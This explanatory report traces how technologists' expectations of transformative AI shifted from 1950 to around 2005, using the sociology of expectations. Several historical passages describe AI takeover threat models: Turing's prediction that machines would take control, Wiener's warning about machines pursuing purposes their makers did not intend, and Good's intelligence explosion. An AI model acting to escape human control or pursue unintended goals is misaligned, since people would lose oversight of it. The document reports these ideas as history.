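# How technologists' expectations of transformative AI have shifted since 1950, and why

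## What expectations are and how sociologists study them

People who build artificial intelligence (AI), fund it or write about it from inside the field have variously expected it to bring prosperity or even an end to death, very little change, or human extinction. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, co-founded an institute to hasten superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for ways to slow its development.

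Technologists' expectations of AI may have shifted because AI improved and the people closest to it saw what was coming. Their community's money, rivalries and social ties may also have shaped their hopes and fears. Sociologists have spent more than thirty years studying how such hopes and fears form around other technologies, including industrial membranes, gene therapy and animal-to-human organ transplants. Their concepts apply fairly directly to AI, though the AI debate also has its own vocabulary.

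### Terms in the AI debate

Transformative AI is AI that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The term is defined by the AI's effects, so it could apply to a single very capable system or to a great many limited ones.

Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI) or high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), is AI that matches people at most or all tasks. Matching people at most tasks is much less demanding than matching them at all tasks, and surveys also differ on whether the machine has to be cheaper than a human worker. These differences in definition alone can lead two groups of forecasters to give dates decades apart.

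A timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive. Forecasters usually give the probability that it will arrive by a certain year, or the year by which they think that probability reaches one half. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, for instance through a disaster from which the survivors could never recover. An extinction estimate, informally called "p(doom)", is the probability someone gives to AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe disempowerment of humanity. An estimate may cover the next ten years or all of the future, and only some assume that superintelligence is built, so a percentage alone is hard to interpret.

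Timelines and extinction estimates can change independently. Someone can expect superintelligence within five years and think it will go well, or expect it in fifty years and think it will probably kill everyone. When a group sounds more pessimistic, either estimate may have changed, or neither may have, because people can become more willing to voice a fear they have held for years.

In this report, a technologist is anyone who researches, builds or funds AI, or who writes about it from within the field. An insider is a technologist who works for a company that trains the most capable models.

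### Looking at the future

In the sociological sense, an expectation is a statement about a technology's future that circulates and leads people to act. A private hunch does not count until someone passes it on, but a forecast that turns out to be false still counts, and may have had large effects in the meantime. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, treated expectations as pictures of a future situation that people use in the present.

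The approach belongs to science and technology studies, the branch of social science that examines how research and engineering get done. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars from sociology, economics and innovation studies, formed in 2002 after observing that young fields rely on visionary claims, which often far exceed the results. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, two British sociologists, Brown and Michael (2003), proposed that scholars should stop trying to predict the future and instead study how people use predictions to persuade others, raise money and coordinate work whose outcome nobody knows. One of their examples is Al Gore's phrase "information superhighway", which made a particular development of the internet seem like the natural next step.

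Drawing on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, Brown and Michael also argued that talk about the future has become so common because competition pushes firms to claim positions in markets that do not exist yet. The harder the competition, the further ahead firms have to reach. This is relevant to AI, where several companies are racing to build something that none of them has achieved.

Scholars who study predictions purely as social acts set aside whether those predictions are correct. Brown and Michael explicitly warned against confusing a picture of the future with the events that follow. Their kind of analysis can explain why a belief spread, but judging whether the belief is true takes other evidence.

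### How a promise becomes an obligation

The founding text of the field is *Promising technology* (1993), the doctoral thesis of the Dutch scholar Harro van Lente. He argued that people turn promises about technology into requirements, and he traced this at three scales. Inside the chemical company Akzo, expectations set one project's research agenda and protected it. He also studied the whole field of membrane technology and, at the scale of a culture, the general faith in technological progress, which he illustrated with the worldwide race for high-definition television.

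The membrane case, which van Lente revisited with his colleague Arie Rip in a 1998 article, shows the steps most clearly. An industrial membrane is a thin synthetic sheet that lets some substances through and blocks others. Researchers had made such sheets for unrelated purposes, such as removing salt from water or cleaning the blood of kidney patients.

First, advocates began to promise "membrane technology" as a single, general ability to make a membrane for almost any separation, useful across many industries. In van Lente's account, a social world then grew up around a technology that was still only a possibility. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, noted that promises at this stage are diffuse pictures, which helps because people with different interests can all see something in them.

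The second step was an agenda, which turned a vague hope into a list of problems. Anyone who accepts that membranes could do all these things will want to know which materials would work, how long they would last and what they would cost to produce. The third step was funding. The Dutch government paid for a national research programme on membranes in the 1980s. Such funding creates what Borup and Konrad call a protected space, in which a project can continue for some years before it is judged by its results.

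In the fourth step, what began as an option became an obligation. Researchers who take money on the basis of a promise have to work on fulfilling it, and the officials who granted the money need the work to succeed. Even people who never made the promise come under pressure, since a chemical company with no membrane project may now have to explain why. This sequence is the promise-requirement cycle, and it repeats because the results of each round are used to make a new, usually more specific promise. Borup and Konrad observed that the gap between promise and practice can shrink as the rounds repeat, but does not always.

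A field's name can do much to build expectations. According to Borup and Konrad, the term "nanotechnology" grouped existing research in physics, chemistry and biochemistry under one heading, which some of the scientists found limiting as well as useful. More broadly, Joly and Le Renard (2021) described how a successful promise makes a new technology look necessary, or at least highly desirable, and aligns the plans of the many people it has drawn in.

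Promises can therefore help to bring about what they describe, which is why sociologists call them "performative". Nerlich (2017) explained that portraying the future in a certain way sets off actions in the present, such as investments, that make that future more likely. For example, if enough investors believe that a kind of chip will matter, companies build factories to make it, students learn to program it, and the chip becomes important as a result.

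The same mechanism makes promises hard to refute. Pesch (2019), in *Democracy versus innovation*, pointed out that when a technology fails, its promoters blame a shortage of resources, saying that there was too little money or too much legislation, or that society was not ready. The promise did depend on resources, so the excuse is never absurd, and the promoters keep their credibility for the next promise.

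However, money cannot make every promise come true. In the early 1990s, researchers expected to transplant pig organs into people. This expectation attracted a great deal of investment, but the money could not make the human immune system accept the organs.

### Hype, disappointment and memory

Brown and Michael studied in detail the case of xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. They read documents going back two decades or more, held discussion groups with members of the public, and interviewed researchers, surgeons, regulators and patients' representatives about what they had once expected. Techniques for transferring human genes into animals had revived xenotransplantation after it fell into disrepute. A leading British company expected clinical trials in 1996. A researcher remembered heart surgeons talking as if people would routinely get a pig heart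 at fifty. A regulator recalled the belief that once doctors had overcome hyperacute rejection, the immediate attack by the patient's immune system, it would all be "plain sailing". But there were further immune barriers, and the hopes collapsed.

Brown (2003), in *Hope Against Hype*, argued that early forecasts are exaggerated because promoters of a new field compete with promoters of other fields for allies and investment, and modest forecasts lose. Brown drew on van Lente to explain why expectations then collapse suddenly. As problems pile up, a technology's advocates need confident statements more, because doubt has begun to threaten their support. They keep making such statements until the effort becomes too great, and expectations collapse all at once. For example, the drug company Novartis withdrew its funding from Imutran, the British xenotransplantation firm, almost overnight, just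 as reports leaked that negative findings had been concealed.

If that account is right, the confidence people in a field express publicly is a poor guide to what they privately think, and it is least reliable just before a collapse.

According to Brown and Michael, the entrepreneurs who raise hopes for a technology often profit early from rising share prices and then move on to a newer field, while investors, patients and public bodies bear the losses if it fails. Brown's example was the genetics company deCODE. The Icelandic government pressed for citizens to be able to buy its shares before the public listing, and many Icelanders invested large sums. After the listing, the shares fell to less than a tenth of their original value.

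Borup and Konrad described this as a cycle of hype and disappointment, after which expectations often grow again, in the same or a changed form. People disappointed by a technology can also misjudge it. One biotechnologist interviewed by Brown and Michael thought that xenotransplantation might return in a second phase, with new people and sturdier methods, and surgeons have since transplanted gene-edited pig kidneys into living patients. In Brown's summary, people overestimate what a technology can do in the short term and tend to get the longer term altogether wrong.

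Van Lente, Spitters and Peine noted in *Comparing technological hype cycles* that consultancies sell models that place a technology on a curve of rising and falling excitement, to help clients decide when to invest. Brown and Michael had already identified a flaw in this type of reasoning. It takes high expectations as a sign that a technology is young, and then takes the technology's youth as the reason its expectations are too high. This is circular, and it reaches a conclusion without examining the technology itself. Anyone who dismisses strong claims about AI as hype simply because they are strong makes the same mistake.

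Disappointment also changes what people remember. Brown and Michael distinguished recalling past expectations ("retrospecting prospects") from using those recollections to argue about the next technology ("prospecting retrospects"). Their interviewees looked back on the early 1990s with some puzzlement. The researcher who remembered the talk of pig hearts said he had never understood the optimism, and a kidney surgeon admitted to "being wise after the event". More generally, people tend to adjust their account of what they used to expect to fit what happened.

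The interviewees also drew different lessons. The kidney surgeon was hopeful about stem cells, then the newest promise in medicine, because he thought that putting a pig kidney into a person goes against basic biology and growing human cells does not. A biotechnologist from the Roslin Institute in Edinburgh, famous for its work on cloning, predicted that stem cells would run into the "same brick walls" and attributed the enthusiasm to researchers' need for money. Both men had lived through the same failure, but they made opposite forecasts about the next field because one blamed biology and the other blamed the way science raises funds. Arguments that appeal to AI's past disappointments likewise depend on whether those are blamed on the technical problem itself or on the way research raises funds.

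### The certainty trough

Distance from the laboratory also affects what people believe about a technology. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) called it an oversimplification to suppose that the people who know a technology best trust it most, and that fear goes with ignorance. He developed his alternative from his research on nuclear missiles, published as a book in 1990.

In the Cold War, only a very accurate intercontinental missile could destroy an enemy's missiles in their silos, but nobody could measure accuracy under wartime conditions. American crews fired test missiles from California towards Kwajalein, a Pacific atoll, whereas in a war the missiles would have flown north over the Arctic on untested paths. The official accuracy figures were inferences from these tests to wartime flights. In *Inventing Accuracy*, MacKenzie (1990) asked how such figures became facts.

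The engineers and analysts who produced the missile programme's figures knew how many judgments had gone into them, and had doubts. The officers and officials who were committed to the programme, and who used the figures but had not made them, were more certain. People who were outside the programme or favoured a rival weapon, such as supporters of the manned bomber, were the most doubtful. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the dip among committed users is called the certainty trough.

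In AI, the counterparts of the engineers would be the people who train and test the models. The committed users would be executives, investors and the businesses that have reorganised themselves around AI. The outsiders would include researchers who favour a different approach and critics who object on economic or moral grounds. If the pattern holds, an investor will speak about AI with fewer caveats than the person who runs the experiments.

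The certainty trough predicts how confident people are, which is separate from how hopeful they are. Builders who are unsure what their systems will become may assign substantial probability to both catastrophe and AI development stalling, while a confident investor assigns little to either. The trough therefore does not predict whether people who build AI will be more frightened than people who buy it.

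Brown and Michael found traces of the pattern in their interviews, where active laboratory researchers were more inclined than potential users to expect problems with stem cells. They called their evidence a small snapshot and added two corrections. First, the trough changes over time, and fewer and fewer people remained in it as the problems of xenotransplantation became known. Second, the same person can be both a producer and a user of knowledge. A scientist produces knowledge in the laboratory and uses it when she asks for investment, and she can move between caution and certainty without feeling any contradiction.

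Brown found both confidence and caution in one document. In January 2000 PE Corporation, the parent of the gene-sequencing company Celera Genomics, issued a typically confident press release. A legal notice beneath the main text, written to protect the company from disappointed investors, warned that Celera's business plan had no precedent and that the value of some of its data was uncertain. Someone who wants to know what AI companies expect will likewise get different answers from their press releases and their legal notices.

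The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists around them, raised a more serious objection. She found it hard to separate producers from users, since large climate simulations draw on work from many places. She also found that the modellers were sometimes less able than some users to identify the shortcomings of their own models. People close to the work know its details, but they can also become attached to it. Both findings apply to AI, where an engineer may build one component of a system and depend on colleagues for the rest. Builders therefore tend to be cautious, but researchers have to check for this in each case, and being close to the work does not by itself make builders' judgment reliable.

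### Fears as expectations

Most of the early research concerned hopes. Borup and Konrad thought that positive expectations outnumbered negative ones in most fields of science and technology, though they singled out energy as a field where threats and risks also shaped research, often through government policy. Fears also meet the definition of expectations, because they describe a future, they circulate, and people act on them.

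A warning can also go through the same four steps. Someone describes a danger. Those who believe the description work out what would have to be known or built to prevent it. A government, company or donor pays for the work, and the researchers who accept the money must then show progress against the danger. Careers, institutes and conferences can grow from a warning just as they did from the promise of membranes. Fear can also speed up a technology. Brown suggested that the threat of "piracy" by commercial rivals may have hurried the public Human Genome Project towards announcing that it was complete.

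Brown argues that hope and fear about a technology reinforce each other because both assume it is immensely powerful. Someone who warns that AI could take control of the world has to accept most of what its promoters say about its future abilities. Such warnings can help a company that sells AI, but they can also cause it serious trouble by attracting regulators and lawsuits, so an alarmed employee is not necessarily advertising the product.

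Unlike a successful promise, a successful warning prevents the thing it describes. If people take costly precautions and no disaster follows, those who gave the warning can say that the precautions worked, and those who dismissed it can say that there was never any danger. Promoters of a failed technology can likewise use Pesch's excuse, a shortage of resources. In both cases the outcome alone is limited evidence of who was right, so it helps to know exactly what people predicted, by when, and on what assumptions about what others would do.

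### Two readings of a mood

There are therefore two ways to understand a change of mood among technologists. The first is that their mood reflects the state of the technology. Insiders see test results, internal forecasts and unreleased models before anyone else does, and their excitement or fear conveys some of that information to the public. If so, their mood should change after the technology does, and it should change among people with different interests, including some who lose by it.

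In the other reading, the mood is a product of social position. People take their expectations from employers, funders and friends. Selection effects (who joins a group and who leaves) and information cascades (people following the visible choices of others) can shift a group's average opinion even if no member learns anything new about AI. If so, the mood should follow money and recruitment, and differ between groups that have seen the same evidence.

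Expectations can reflect both people's social position and what they have learned about the technology, as they did in xenotransplantation. The prominent researcher whom Brown and Michael interviewed said that part of the early enthusiasm came from a large drug company with an obvious market for medicines that suppress organ rejection. The later pessimism came largely from immune barriers that researchers had met in the laboratory. The same people went from enthusiasm to pessimism within about ten years.

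Both can also affect one person at the same time. An employee who tests an AI company's newest model may be alarmed by the results, which she can see because the company hired her. Her colleagues' alarm may have led her to look harder or to read an ambiguous result as a bad one. Brown, quoting the anthropologist Sarah Franklin, warned against supposing that one can "factor out the hype" and be left with the facts. One can still ask how much of a particular group's mood at a particular time came from each source.

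## 1950 to 1987: promises, funding and disappointment

The field of AI took its name from a summer workshop that John McCarthy, a young mathematician, organised at Dartmouth College in 1956. Several of the first researchers publicly predicted what machines would do and by when, and enough time has passed to compare their forecasts with what happened.

### What the founders expected

Muehlhauser (2016), a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traced many of these forecasts to the original publications. He concluded that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers have often made the famous predictions sound bolder than they were. The best-known forecasters were Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist; Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); and I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker at Bletchley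 Park.

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997 |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines will be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years | No machine came close by 1980 |
| 1962 | Good | Machines will begin to improve themselves explosively in about 1978 | Nothing of the kind happened |
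| 1967 | Minsky | Within a generation, the problem of creating AI will be substantially solved | In the late 1990s computers still could not hold an ordinary conversation |
| 1970 | Good | A machine far more intelligent than any human will exist by about 1994, give or take ten years | None existed by 2004 |

People usually date Simon's "any work" forecast to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with customers face to face. But Simon's reason was economic. People can keep jobs that machines could also do if the machines are worth more elsewhere. He still predicted that machines would be capable of all human work by 1980, which was wrong.

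Minsky may not have made the boldest forecast attributed to him. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article also gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald and claimed that a robot called Shakey could explore the Moon for months, although it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later said that he had agreed with McCarthy's estimate of between four and four hundred years, but the earliest evidence of this that Muehlhauser found dates from 1981. Minsky certainly did write the confident 1967 forecast.

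Many early researchers believed that chess contained the essence of intelligence, so a program that played it well would have solved most of the problem. They also expected to find out fairly quickly how people think. Work on robots changed their minds. Donald Michie, who ran the machine intelligence department at the University of Edinburgh, pointed out in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) that everyone is a grandmaster at moving around and handling objects, having practised for most of their waking life, and so people do not notice how difficult it is. He called the software that guided the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon and back a masterpiece, but it did not need to make plans, because simple equations described its world and its programmers had written routines for every probable situation. A trip to the tobacconist was much harder to program, since the stairs might be blocked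 or the front door locked.

Some experts had doubted the optimists from the start. On a panel in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, that machines would soon do far more. Minsky offered several bets on what computers would eventually do, and Pierce replied, "how long do we have to wait?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had attended the Dartmouth workshop, but in 1963 he wrote that first-rate machine translation would require some notion of meaning and might take a long time. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field's methods in a report for the RAND Corporation, an American think tank. Fifty years later, Muehlhauser found the report largely correct, though he was not sure he would have agreed with it at the time.

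Most early papers contain no view on timing, and Muehlhauser suspects that doubters had less reason than optimists to publish one. The famous forecasts are therefore a poor guide to what a typical researcher believed, though they show that leading researchers could be wrong by decades. Only five of the 65 individual forecasts in a later collection came from the earliest AI scientists, too few to establish how wrong AI forecasts usually are.

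### Three early warnings

In 1950 Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would be able to fool roughly three in ten questioners in a five-minute typed conversation. According to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early arguments about the dangers of AI, Turing thought a year later that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip human abilities, and that people should at some stage expect them "to take control".

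Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave a different warning in 1960, that the purpose people put into a machine may not be the one they really want. If the machine also works too fast for anyone to intervene, he argued, it may do great harm before its makers notice the mismatch.

The most influential argument came from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would be better at it than any human engineer. Since humans had designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it should be able to design a better one. That machine could then design a still better one, and so on. Good called this process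 an "intelligence explosion", and later writers call it recursive self-improvement. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but whether it would depends on how hard each further improvement is. If every improvement is half as large as the one before, all the improvements together never amount to twice the first, however many generations of machines follow. If each improvement is at least as large as the last, the total grows without limit. Good's definition does not settle which would happen, so people who accept the rest of his argument can still disagree about this.

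The argument also leaves open when anyone will build the first ultraintelligent machine, and Good guessed at that separately. In 1959 he expected a really useful artificial brain in about twenty years. In 1962 he named 1978 and a cost of about $500 million, and by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994. He underestimated how hard it would be to build the first machine, but this does not test his argument about what would happen afterwards, because nobody had built one.

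Good's 1965 paper also gave readers who accepted its argument a reason to hurry rather than hold back. It opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

### Why the warnings moved so few people

Michie's 1973 article includes the earliest known survey of experts on human-level AI. In 1972, sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field estimated when computers would reach adult human intelligence. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27% expected this within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. Most thought that success would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to atrophy. Of those who answered a question on the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial,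 and a few called it overwhelming.

*Michie Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that collects AI forecasts, notes that Michie said little about the method and may not have run the poll himself. Respondents did not give probabilities. The takeover question had no time limit, and "takeover" could mean anything from dependence on computers to human extinction, so the answers cannot be compared with modern extinction estimates. Still, the median respondent expected human-level AI between 1992 and 2022, a far more cautious forecast than Simon's or Minsky's. Nearly half of those who answered the takeover question saw a serious risk.

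Michie had tried to get his colleagues to discuss that risk. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, used archives to reconstruct a meeting that Michie convened in June 1972 at Villa Serbelloni in Italy. Nine of the ten members came from machine intelligence and related industries, and the tenth was a director of the Bank of Scotland. They listed dangers that included losing control of systems too complex to understand, giving tyrants better surveillance tools, and "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence". They also suggested remedies, such as auditing computer programs, but in their joint statement they made no commitment to act and said that the technology needed more time to develop. McCarthy thought it too early to speculate, although he was confident that AI itself would help people choose better policies.

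Powell considers the claim that it was too early "disingenuous" and attributes it partly to money. In early 1972 Michie knew that a government-backed review would probably cost him much of his funding. He had first proposed a conference on the "social responsibility" of researchers, entirely about threats. By the time it met, the title referred to "social implications", and its report included about as many benefits as risks. This is good evidence that money influenced Michie, but Powell says that more research is needed on how the other members' worries about funding combined with their faith in the research. There is also a simpler explanation. Robots in 1972 were at the stage of stacking rings on pegs, so many people who thought a takeover possible must have seen no hurry. Shannon had written in 1963 that this bridge was a long way off, "if we ever have to cross it at all".

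The choice of people and papers also limited the discussion. Michie and Good had been close friends since Bletchley Park, and Michie put Good's 1965 paper on the reading list but left out Wiener's. The director of the villa said the group badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

The warning about AI produced a list of problems but went no further in the promise-requirement cycle. No institute or career yet depended on preventing the danger. Michie asked for £4,000 for a two-year study and tried to hold further meetings in Greece in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but he could not secure the money or the participants.

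### Translation, Lighthill and the first cuts

In the 1950s and early 1960s the US government readily funded attempts to translate scientific texts by computer. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John Pierce, who had been sceptical in 1961, concluded that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none would do so soon. The government then cancelled its funding for machine translation.

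Michie thought these projects failed because their researchers assumed a machine could translate a text without understanding its subject. He used an example from Terry Winograd, a researcher on language programs. In it, city councillors refuse some women a permit for a demonstration, either "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated revolution". A reader knows at once that "they" means the councillors in the first case and the women in the second, but working this out takes knowledge of politics that no dictionary or grammar contains.

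In Britain the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who specialised in fluid dynamics, to assess AI. In his 1973 report, he recommended moving money from robotics to medical and industrial applications. He was especially critical of Michie's work, and the government ended support for AI research at all but two universities. Michie (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, still called the result a "shotgun divorce" between the study of the mind and the engineering of useful systems. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, also reduced its AI funding around this time.

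Some writers call this the first "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest. But the American researcher Nils Nilsson regarded 1975 to 1985 as boom years, because the promise of useful applications kept total funding up. The decline lasted longer for neural networks, programs loosely modelled on brain cells. In 1969 Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert proved that simple versions had severe limits, and funding for neural network research fell to almost nothing.

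Pierce was right about the machine translation of his time, but those who gave up on neural networks misjudged the longer term, since today's most capable AI systems are neural networks. In 1965, Good guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuits. His dates were wrong, but he anticipated the method better than many researchers who were more careful about dates.

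### Expert systems and the warning of 1984

The next boom grew out of a method for limiting an old problem, the combinatorial explosion. When a program searches for a solution by trying possibilities, their number multiplies at every step and soon overwhelms it. DENDRAL, a Stanford program that identified chemical compounds, used stored knowledge to reduce the number. In one example from Michie's article, more than 14.7 million arrangements of atoms fitted a compound's formula. Rules about chemical stability and one kind of measurement reduced these to about 1.3 million, and a second measurement left only one. Such programs, which apply rules from human specialists to a narrow task, became known as expert systems.

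By 1986 an expert system called R1, which configured orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. In 1981 Japan announced the "Fifth Generation" project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The United States responded with a research consortium, and Britain restored the funding it had cut after Lighthill's report. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

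Muehlhauser argues that people in this boom were excited about products, and that few were thinking of human-level AI. The collection of forecasts has only three dated predictions from 1971 to 1992 of anything like human-level AI, and all three rest on trends in computing power that have little to do with expert systems.

In 1984 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a panel on whether expectations had risen too high. In the published transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), Drew McDermott of Yale reported deep unease among researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years. He described a worst case, which he did not think likely, in which the big government projects failed, every startup went under and nobody could get money for AI, a condition some people already called the "AI Winter".

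His Yale colleague Roger Schank was more worried. Large companies, he said, were setting up AI groups and staffing them with people who had read a book or two. When these groups disappointed, the companies' presidents could complain to senior defence officials, and research would suffer. Schank admitted that he had overpromised too. Ten years earlier a colleague had warned him that his goals were too hard, and he had answered that he could reach them in ten years. "It's been ten years. I haven't done them," he told the audience.

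The Wikipedia article *AI winter* attributes this warning to both Schank and Minsky, but the transcript does not list Minsky among the panellists. He and Schank did express doubts in *Fortune* that year, arguing that expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old programming techniques that cheaper computers had made practical.

The rest of the panel was calmer. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who had developed R1, said the customers he met were often more cautious than he was and would not abandon AI just because it fell short of their wildest hopes. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected some companies to fail but thought government funding would hold steady or increase. Three years later the commercial AI industry began to collapse, much as Schank had feared.

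This only partly fits MacKenzie's certainty trough, in which committed users are more certain than producers. Ohlander, whose agency funded AI, was confident, while several researchers were uneasy. But John McDermott, who had built the most successful expert system, was among the least worried. Experience of the previous disappointment may have mattered more than closeness to the work, since Drew McDermott said the unease was among the longer-serving researchers.

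Self-interest does not clearly explain Schank's warning. He ran a software company and stood to lose from a collapse in business confidence, but as a professor he was losing students to industry and wanted more of them to choose research. The panel's doubts concerned products that would succeed or fail within a few years, which researchers could judge far better than the distant effects of machines that nobody had built.

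None of the panellists raised the danger Turing had foreseen. Mitch Waldrop, a journalist from *Science*, reported that the public feared losing privacy, jobs and control over their lives. He used the term "Frankenstein Anxiety" for the fear of being out of work.

### Winters and inevitability

For a doctoral thesis at Edinburgh, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) studied historical documents and interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain between 2017 and 2019. The interviewees said hype can harm their research by making people hope for or fear more than it can deliver, but many admitted that they often have to exaggerate slightly to secure funds. Some were "romantic" researchers who wanted to understand intelligence, and others adapted their proposals to whatever governments were funding. The interviews cover only one country and predate ChatGPT, but researchers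 had felt pressure to exaggerate decades earlier. In 1982 Patrick Winston of MIT recalled that when funding was hard to get, researchers had been "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration".

Galanos also argues that the idea of an "AI winter" is misleading. AI is a bundle of techniques, and some continue to develop while others lose support. Enthusiasm also tends to move from one group of people to another, often under a new name, rather than disappear. At the 1984 panel, a man from a large company said his team was already dropping the term "AI" and replacing "expert systems" with "knowledge systems". The word "winter" also suggests that collapses recur as regularly as seasons, but two collapses are too few to show such a pattern.

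Some people have made the opposite mistake and treated the arrival of transformative AI as certain. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Fisher and Severini, two scholars in Georgetown University's Department of Government, argued that disagreements about whether AI will transform society depend less on technical knowledge than on beliefs about how history works. One of their examples is the historian Henry Adams, who noticed in the 1900s that coal output kept doubling, extended the pattern to human thought, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini warned that believing a technology is inevitable also encourages a race to build it, since anyone who thinks it will come regardless has a reason to be first.

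Their criticism applies most strongly to people who say that AI must transform society. It applies much less to a forecaster who says that AI probably will if present trends continue, and who can be right or wrong about those trends. Belief in inevitability can also discourage precautions. The researchers at Villa Serbelloni put off acting until machines had improved, assuming that machines would improve whatever the researchers did.

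## 1988 to 2005: transhumanists turn from hope to fear

While the market for expert systems was collapsing, a small group of transhumanists in California expected far more of technology than any AI company had promised. Transhumanists believe that people should use science to overcome the limits of human biology, including ageing and death. In 1988 Max More, a British philosopher studying in Los Angeles, and his friend Tom Bell started a magazine called *Extropy*. An email list and a non-profit, the Extropy Institute, followed in the early 1990s, and the people involved called themselves Extropians.

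In late 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been one of the list's most impatient members, concluded that the AI he had planned to build could have killed everyone. Others in the movement stayed optimistic.

### What the Extropians hoped for

In *The Extropian Principles* (1996), More set out five principles. "Boundless expansion" meant an unlimited lifespan and the settlement of space. "Self-transformation" meant improving one's own mind and body, and "intelligent technology" meant using science to get past natural limits. "Spontaneous order" was a political principle, borrowed from free-market economics, that complex systems work better when nobody directs them. "Dynamic optimism" meant expecting good things and acting to bring them about.

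Max More hoped that medicine would defeat ageing. Doctors might preserve those who died too soon until someone could revive them, and eventually people might move their minds out of biological bodies, which he called uploading. AI was one of more than a dozen technologies he listed. He mentioned that "some of us" expected the Singularity, a time of change so fast that nobody can foresee life beyond it.

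The principles expressed little fear. More favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but he also complained of an environmentalism that "hallucinates catastrophe" and described gloom as something to dismiss. When a reporter from the Ottawa Citizen (1995) asked him about pollution, he suggested privatising the air. He also wanted to preserve the Earth, because Extropians planned to live long enough to return to it.

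The Observer (1995) found a subculture with its own T-shirts, handshake and greeting ("Upward and Outward!"). Some members chose new names, including More, formerly Max O'Connor. But the list also attracted serious thinkers, including Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University; the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom; and Hal Finney, a cryptographer who later received the first bitcoin payment. More's reading list included Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged* as well as *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler's book on nanotechnology (building things atom by atom), and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*.

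### Three arguments from faster computers

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated that doing the work of the retina's nerve cells would take about a billion calculations a second. Scaling this up to the whole brain gave about ten trillion. Extending the long-run fall in the price of computing, he concluded that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. He expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years.

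Moravec thought these robots would displace humanity, but he did not mind because he regarded them as humanity's children. He thought people who wanted to keep up could have a robot surgeon replace their brain with a computer simulation, one thin layer at a time, while they stayed awake.

Supercomputers had passed ten trillion calculations a second by 2002, yet no machine came close to human intelligence. Moravec had extrapolated hardware speeds well, but a fast enough computer still needs the right program, and he could not use his curve to predict when that program would exist.

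In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He based this largely on the same hardware trend. Because AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for decades, he gave a range that people could check, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He described four possible routes: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain.

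Vinge then reasoned, much as Good had in 1965, that smarter minds would build still smarter ones. He expected human models of the future to stop working at that point, which he called the Singularity.

Vinge also described how he could be wrong. At a workshop in 1992, most participants had accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A few thought that single neurons did far more than people generally believed, which would leave computers up to ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. If computer speed doubled every two years, closing a gap that large would take about sixty-six years. Vinge thought that in this case hardware progress might level off first and the Singularity might never come.

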